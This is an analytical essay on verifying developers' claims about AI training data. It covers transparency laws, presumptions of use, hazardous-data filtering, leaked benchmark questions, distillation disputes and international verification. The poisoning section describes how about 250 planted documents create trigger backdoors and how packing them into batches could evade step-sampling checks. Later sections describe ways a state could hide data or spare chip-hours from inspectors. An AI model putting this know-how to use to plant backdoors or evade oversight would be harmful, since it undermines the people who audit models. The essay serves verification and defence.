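California's law AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to a ruling quoted by Nathan and colleagues. The topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). AB 2013 doesn't set a fine of its own or require any agency to compare the summaries with the data.

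Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies already working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. But a developer can address copyright without naming any works. For example, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, states in its training data documentation that its datasets include public-domain content and content that "may be subject to intellectual property protection". The same is true of almost any large collection of web pages. In *Inkling*, Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation.

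xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that the law violates the US Constitution in three ways, listed in AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. It says that the law compels speech, takes its property by destroying its trade secrets, and is too vague.

Supporters of California's law reply that the public needs to know how companies build these systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in its brief to the appeals court, summarised in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. CAIDP, a policy group, objects that xAI claims to own secrets in personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people.

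Both sides' arguments depend on how much detail a "high-level summary" must contain. A developer that can comply with a few general sentences reveals hardly any secrets, but also tells the publisher very little. Requiring the developer to name its sources would help the publisher but also strengthen xAI's trade-secret argument.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026, finding only that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The appeals court had not published a decision by late November, so the law was still in force.

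### A subpoena for rights holders

In the United States, rights holders usually have to sue before they can demand a developer's records. The TRAIN Act, a bill sponsored by Senator Peter Welch, would let them get the records before suing. A copyright owner could ask a federal court for a subpoena ordering the developer to provide copies of the owner's works or records that identify them with certainty (Office of Senator Welch, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025*, 2025).

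According to PolicyRisk's *TRAIN Act*, the owner would have to swear to a good-faith belief that the developer had used its works. The owner could use the records only to protect its rights. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill also contains confidentiality rules and penalties for bad-faith requests. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the works unless the developer proved otherwise.

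The publisher would get an answer about its own articles, which neither the EU summary nor AB 2013 offers. But the developer would run the search. If the developer reported finding nothing, the publisher would have only an unproven exclusion claim. The developer might have searched only for exact copies, or in only some of its datasets. The presumption would not help, because the developer would appear to have complied. To find out more, the publisher would have to sue and ask for an inspection.

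The bill has made little progress. Robertson (2026), in *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House*, reports that it first reached the House of Representatives in January 2026. It then went to the Judiciary Committee. The Senate version had not moved past its introduction by the end of August.

### Presuming that a work was used

Normally, the publisher has to prove that the developer used its articles. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes the developer used them unless the developer proves otherwise.

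In France, Senator Laure Darcos has proposed a presumption of use for civil cases. The bill's only article, quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), would apply the presumption once some indication from an AI system's development, deployment or output made the use of a work plausible.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026. On 18 November, a National Assembly committee adopted a compromise amendment, according to Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*. The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time, so only the Senate had passed it. The far-right National Rally had filed a series of further amendments, which Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, describes as an attempt to slow the bill down.

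In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to call for an EU-wide presumption (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) would apply the presumption only to developers that had not fully met their transparency duties. But it would make those duties much stricter, requiring developers to list every protected work they used. A trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, could notify the rights holders.

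The Parliament also maintains that merely identifying the works does not disclose trade secrets. That is doubtful for a complete list, because under the EU's trade secrets directive the selection of works can itself be a secret. Sending the list to the intermediary in confidence would reduce the risk of exposing it. The publisher could also test whether the list was complete. If an article containing a random marker was missing from the list, but the model assigned the marker an unusually high probability, the developer would have to explain why.

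The resolution isn't binding, and the Parliament can't propose the law itself. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission said only that it would "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rights holders get information. It did not promise a presumption.

*Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), proposed by a French deputy, would have exempted developers from the presumption if they met the AI Act's existing transparency rules. A developer could then have qualified by publishing a summary that doesn't identify any works. The committee rejected the amendment.

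### Who can know, and who can prove it?

Supporters of a presumption argue that only the developer knows what data it used. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), a commentary in a French law journal, argues that secret training data deprives rights holders of an effective remedy in court. American publishers can use discovery, which has no close equivalent in France.

The argument for a presumption is strongest when the publisher can prove everything except that the developer trained on the article. Suppose the publisher's server logs show that the developer's crawler copied the flood article. The developer may have trained on it or filtered it out, and only the developer has the records that would show which, so it is reasonable to ask the developer to produce them. If the model reproduces several hundred distinctive words of the article, the publisher already has strong evidence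 and hardly needs a presumption.

Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece against the French bill, argues that developers would face the impossible task of proving a negative. It also predicts more lawsuits and harm to French AI companies. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral and the industry association Afnum also oppose the bill.

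The risk of weak claims depends on what a court accepts as an indication. A membership inference test with a false positive rate of 1 percent would flag about 100 of the publisher's 10,000 articles even if the developer used none. If one flag were enough, anyone with a large archive could trigger the presumption against any developer. Courts could avoid this by asking for evidence with a known, low error rate, such as a random marker, or for a record that the developer had obtained the article.

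Proving a negative is difficult but not always impossible. A developer that committed to its dataset before training could offer an absence proof, and a training record or a signed statement from secure hardware to show that it used no other data. The court would still have to decide whether near-copies count.

Such a proof would cost too much for most existing models, but a civil court doesn't require mathematical certainty. It could accept the finding of a confidential audit instead, which would let a developer rebut the presumption without making its trade secrets public. The auditor could still miss a hidden dataset, so the court would have to decide how much evidence of completeness to demand. If it demanded none, a dishonest developer could rebut the presumption by withholding the relevant data from the auditor.

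Some honest developers would still lose. One that deleted its data before any law required it to keep records may have nothing to show an auditor. The French bill also covers companies that provide AI systems, many of which build on another company's model and can't search its training data. A legislature could reduce the unfairness by applying the presumption only to models trained after the law takes effect, and by letting system providers rely on evidence from the model's developer.

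A presumption therefore decides who loses on this point when nobody can prove what a developer used, without revealing what that was. That gives developers a reason to keep good records, which they don't have if missing records hurt only the publisher. A developer that loses on this point could still win the case. EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, so the developer could accept that it used the articles and argue that it was allowed to.

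## Safety disputes: filtered, leaked and poisoned training data

A presumption can decide who pays when nobody can prove what a developer used, but it can't make a model safe. Safety disputes usually start with the developer claiming that it removed dangerous material before training. This exclusion claim covers a whole subject, such as biological weapons, whereas a publisher asks about particular articles that it can identify and supply.

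A regulator may have no list of the documents that should be absent from the training data, and such a list would be dangerous. A publisher that overlooks a tenth of its articles recovers less in damages, but a regulator that overlooks a few hundred documents may miss enough to change how a model behaves. However, a regulator can set conditions before training starts, so it can require the commitments and training records that a publisher usually finds missing after it sues.

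### What developers say they removed

When OpenAI released a model with open weights in August 2025, it said it had filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes this statement, as well as Stella Biderman, director of the research lab EleutherAI, who said that the large companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several leading developers mention such filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

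Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they removed. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. An auditor can compare a dataset with a catalogue of known viruses, so these claims are easier to check than a claim to have removed "harmful content".

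### What filtering achieves

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed public account of a filter. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, using harmless biology related to weapons as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A language model drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two of these keywords, or 8.42 percent of the pre-training documents. For the final stage of training, the researchers also tried passing such documents to a second program, which cleared about half.

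The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On one version of the biology test, they did no better than chance. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, while methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

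An experiment at Anthropic had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document with a classifier, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

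(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

After either experiment, a developer could truthfully say it had filtered its data. A useful claim would have to include the filter, the threshold and the measured effect.

A claim about filtering would also have to specify whether the filter deletes whole documents or individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for unwanted capabilities and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. When they deleted whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they deleted individual medical tokens, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

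One version of the token filter leaves medical words in the text but stops the model from learning to predict them. An auditor who searched that corpus would find many medical words and might wrongly accuse the developer of not filtering it. To check this kind of claim, the auditor has to read the training code as well as the data.

### Checking a filter without spreading what it removed

A verifier can check that a developer deleted everything a certain filter flagged, but checking that no dangerous knowledge is left is much harder, because the filter may have missed some. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a developer must either miss some dangerous content or delete data that the model needs for harmless purposes.

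Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contained 100,000 dangerous ones and the filter caught 95 percent of them. Running the same filter again would find none of the remaining 5,000, because it has already missed them. The verifier needs its own classifier. The developer should commit to the corpus before seeing this classifier, because otherwise the developer could remove only the documents that it would flag. The zero-knowledge system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues follows this order.

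Proving the result for a random sample would not help much, because the verifier would need about 600,000 documents to have a 95 percent chance of including one of the 5,000. Scanning the whole corpus is more practical. O'Brien and colleagues' complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier accounted for less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

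An auditor on the developer's premises could run such a scan, or a program in secure hardware could run it and report only the number of flagged documents. The flagged documents should stay where they are, because together they would form a collection of the material that worries the regulator. The keyword list needs protection too. The scan must also cover the fine-tuning data, and the verifier still needs a training record or an attestation that ties the scanned corpus to the model.

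In Chen and colleagues' tests on artificial documents, the most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed documents and false alarms. But when they used it as a second step in the real filter, the model's knowledge of weapons rose slightly. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A regulator should therefore ask to see how a classifier performs on documents from the corpus itself.

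Images of child sexual abuse are the strictest case, because in most countries an auditor may not legally keep examples for comparison. Child-protection organisations instead maintain lists of hashes of known images, computed so that slightly altered copies have similar values. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University used such hashes to search LAION-5B, a public list of links to images that developers had used to train image generators. With help from a Canadian child-protection centre, he confirmed more than 1,000 abuse images. A program could run the same search on a secret dataset and release only the number of matches, but it would miss any image not already on the lists.

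A regulator could also test the model instead of the data. Multiple-choice scores are a crude measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer got 46 percent of the questions right on a standard biology test. The speed of relearning might be more informative. If a developer merely suppressed the knowledge after training, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning should bring it back, while a model that never learned it should need thousands. But O'Brien and colleagues designed their fine-tuning attacks to measure safety, not to expose a false claim about data.

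A model can also relearn slowly because the developer trained it to do badly on the forbidden text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on a filtered corpus and, at intervals, adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. At a billion weights, this model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. The method uses the forbidden text during training, so the regulator might be content with the slow relearning but would be wrong to conclude that the text was absent.

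### Leaked test questions

Developers who report test scores also claim, in effect, that the questions were not in the training data, because a score means little if they were. In July 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues challenged the scores of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of maths problems. The model completed about 55 percent of the questions exactly, compared with about 4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model completed none of the questions in a set published after Qwen2.5.

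Alibaba's developers had already written in the Qwen2.5 technical report that they removed training texts that overlapped with test questions. Their stated rule was to remove a text if it shared at least 13 tokens with a question, in the same order, and these made up at least 60 percent of the shorter of the two.

Both accounts may be true. The problems have been public since 2021, and copies with different formatting could have passed through the filter. The completions are strong evidence that the model trained on the questions, since neither another model nor a newer set of problems gave a similar result. They don't show that anyone at Alibaba included the questions on purpose. An auditor could search the corpus to find out how the questions got in. Because the questions are public, the auditor wouldn't have to keep anything secret from the developer.

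For future models, the developer could keep a signed record of each training step. Liu and Sharma list leaked test questions among the problems their system should expose. Tests based on the order of the questions can also help if the developer trained on the file as published.

### Did one model learn from another?

Distillation means training a model on the answers of another model. OpenAI's terms of use forbid this for competing products. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it gave no details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024, and believed that these people had links to DeepSeek.

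DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. The company told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text from OpenAI's models.

The two companies therefore disagree about how the text reached DeepSeek. A test that found ChatGPT's answers in DeepSeek's model would not settle this, because people post such answers online. Usage logs are better evidence, but they show only what an account received. OpenAI would need DeepSeek's training records to show what happened to the text afterwards, and it can't easily get those from a company in China.

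OpenAI could prepare for the next dispute with a variant of the planted marker, drawing a random watermark for each account and slightly adjusting the wording of all answers to that account. A model trained on one account's answers should then favour that account's pattern over patterns OpenAI drew but never used. Answers posted by other customers would carry other patterns, which would help distinguish deliberate distillation from ordinary web crawling. OpenAI would still have to prove who controlled the account, and the other developer could weaken the watermark by rewording the answers.

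### How few documents can poison a model

Filtering and leakage claims concern material the developer knows about. A poisoned document is one that somebody plants in the training data to make the model misbehave, often only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents across training sets of very different sizes. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, so larger training sets would offer some protection. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, half of them on about 20 tokens per weight and the rest on about 10 or 40. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training data that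 taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is less dangerous than many others.

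Suppose a developer trains on 250 poisoned documents that it left out of its record, and a verifier repeats 1 percent of the steps at random. The chance of catching the developer depends on how many batches contain the documents:

| Batches with poisoned documents | Chance of repeating at least one |
|---|---|
| 250 | 92% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

If the developer shuffles the 250 documents into a long run, nearly every one lands in a different batch, and a 1 percent check works well. But all 250 would fit into a single batch of the size Choi and colleagues used, and the same check would almost certainly miss them there.

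However, an attacker who packs the poisoned documents together may need more of them. In further experiments with a model of 6.9 billion weights, Souly and colleagues put poisoned examples into up to half of each affected batch. The more poisoned examples each of these batches contained, the more the model had to be trained on in total before the backdoor worked. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a single batch provides only one.

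If this is right, a verifier could set its checking rate according to the smallest number of batches that creates a backdoor. If that number were 50, the verifier would have to repeat about 6 percent of the steps to be 95 percent sure of catching one of those batches. Nobody has established the minimum, and it may vary by kind of backdoor. Checking a random sample of the documents instead of the steps is impractical at this scale. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a verifier would need about 18 million checks for a 99 percent chance of exposing 250 additions to a billion documents.

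### When the record is true

These calculations assume that the developer is hiding the poisoned documents. If an outsider planted them on websites and the developer copied them unknowingly, the record lists them like any other page. Repeating the training steps then reproduces the recorded weights, and a zero-knowledge proof or a signature from a secure chip is still valid. These methods show which data produced a model, so they do not protect against bad data that the developer has declared.

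An auditor would have to find the poisoned documents by their content, usually without knowing the trigger. A classifier that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would produce a million false alarms in a corpus of a billion documents. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flag in 4,000 would be correct. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that planted text must first survive the developer's cleaning. It examines how such text could enter the large web collections that make up most training data through content that third parties inject into web pages.

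Once someone discovers the backdoor, a reliable record lets an expert search the committed corpus for the trigger, find every document that contains it and see where each came from. The developer can then warn others who copied the same pages, and it can't quietly delete the evidence that its own crawler collected them.

Even a true and complete account of the training data doesn't settle whether a model is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass content screening and still make a model misaligned.

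### Agreements between states

Unlike a national regulator, a foreign state cannot fine a developer that lies or send in an auditor, and it may suspect that the developer's government is helping the developer. Disclosure is also riskier between states. The foreign state's list of dangerous documents could reveal what its weapons experts know, and the developer's training data may include military secrets.

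*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how inspectors might check training data under these conditions. Inspectors could compare token frequencies with those of ordinary text, or have an AI model look for suspicious content. They could also ask the developer to trace a random sample of the data to a public dataset or an outside supplier. Baker and colleagues conclude that such checks can strengthen other methods but can't verify compliance on their own.

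A state could disguise what it trains on, for example by encoding biological sequences as something else. It could also hide a message in a public dataset and then truthfully name that dataset as the source. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing only public datasets old enough to make this impractical, but the models would then have outdated data.

They therefore combine data checks with an account of how each data centre used its chips. Inspectors measure how long the chips were active, for instance with electricity meters, and compare this with the time that the declared work should have taken:

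chip-hours explained = declared operations / (a chip's maximum operations per hour × share of the maximum achieved)

Suppose a state declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that maximum, the run would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the meters show 7 million, little time is left for a secret run. But if the chips ran at 50 percent, the declared run took only 5.6 million chip-hours, and the state could have used the other 1.4 million for something else. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume a high level of efficiency, which protects against this trick but can make an honest, less efficient state look suspicious.

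Chip accounting also makes training records harder to forge, because inspectors would notice the computing power used for a second training run. But adding 250 documents to a run would change its electricity use too little to detect, so the method is better suited to finding secret training runs than secret data.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also focuses on chips because they are physical objects, which states can count and guard more easily than data or algorithms. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that about five years of serious work could make it possible. One of their schemes would need monitoring devices in data centres and a separate facility that both sides have inspected, much like Shavit's trusted cluster.

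The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with extreme risks from AI, takes a similar approach. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) work through three example goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips aren't running a large training job, and confirming that safety tests use the right model. None of these requires looking at training data. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a rough proxy for risk, partly because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to write better rules. They would have inspectors repeat some declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but they call building one "a tall order".

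A sealed facility matters more for data than for chips, because an inspector who copies a dataset leaves with all of its value. In Cankaya's more recent design, also from MIRI, one possible treaty rule would require developers to lodge commitments to every checkpoint and the training data behind it with at least one independent body. The data would never leave the developer's site, even in encrypted form. Cankaya also warns that a mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise, a false alarm could destroy the treaty, and a cheater could blame every discovery on a malfunction.

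*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to show that a data centre is not training a frontier model while it continues to answer users' questions. If the method works, inspectors would not need to learn what data any model was trained on, but it is useful only for an agreement that bans frontier training in that data centre.

Staff may be able to reveal more than instruments can detect about violations of rules on the data itself. The RAND and MIRI reports both recommend protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, which states could start doing without new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that the results would depend on how many people took part in a violation and how loyal they were. Many engineers would probably know about a secret training run on thousands of chips, but one person working alone can add 250 documents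 to a dataset.
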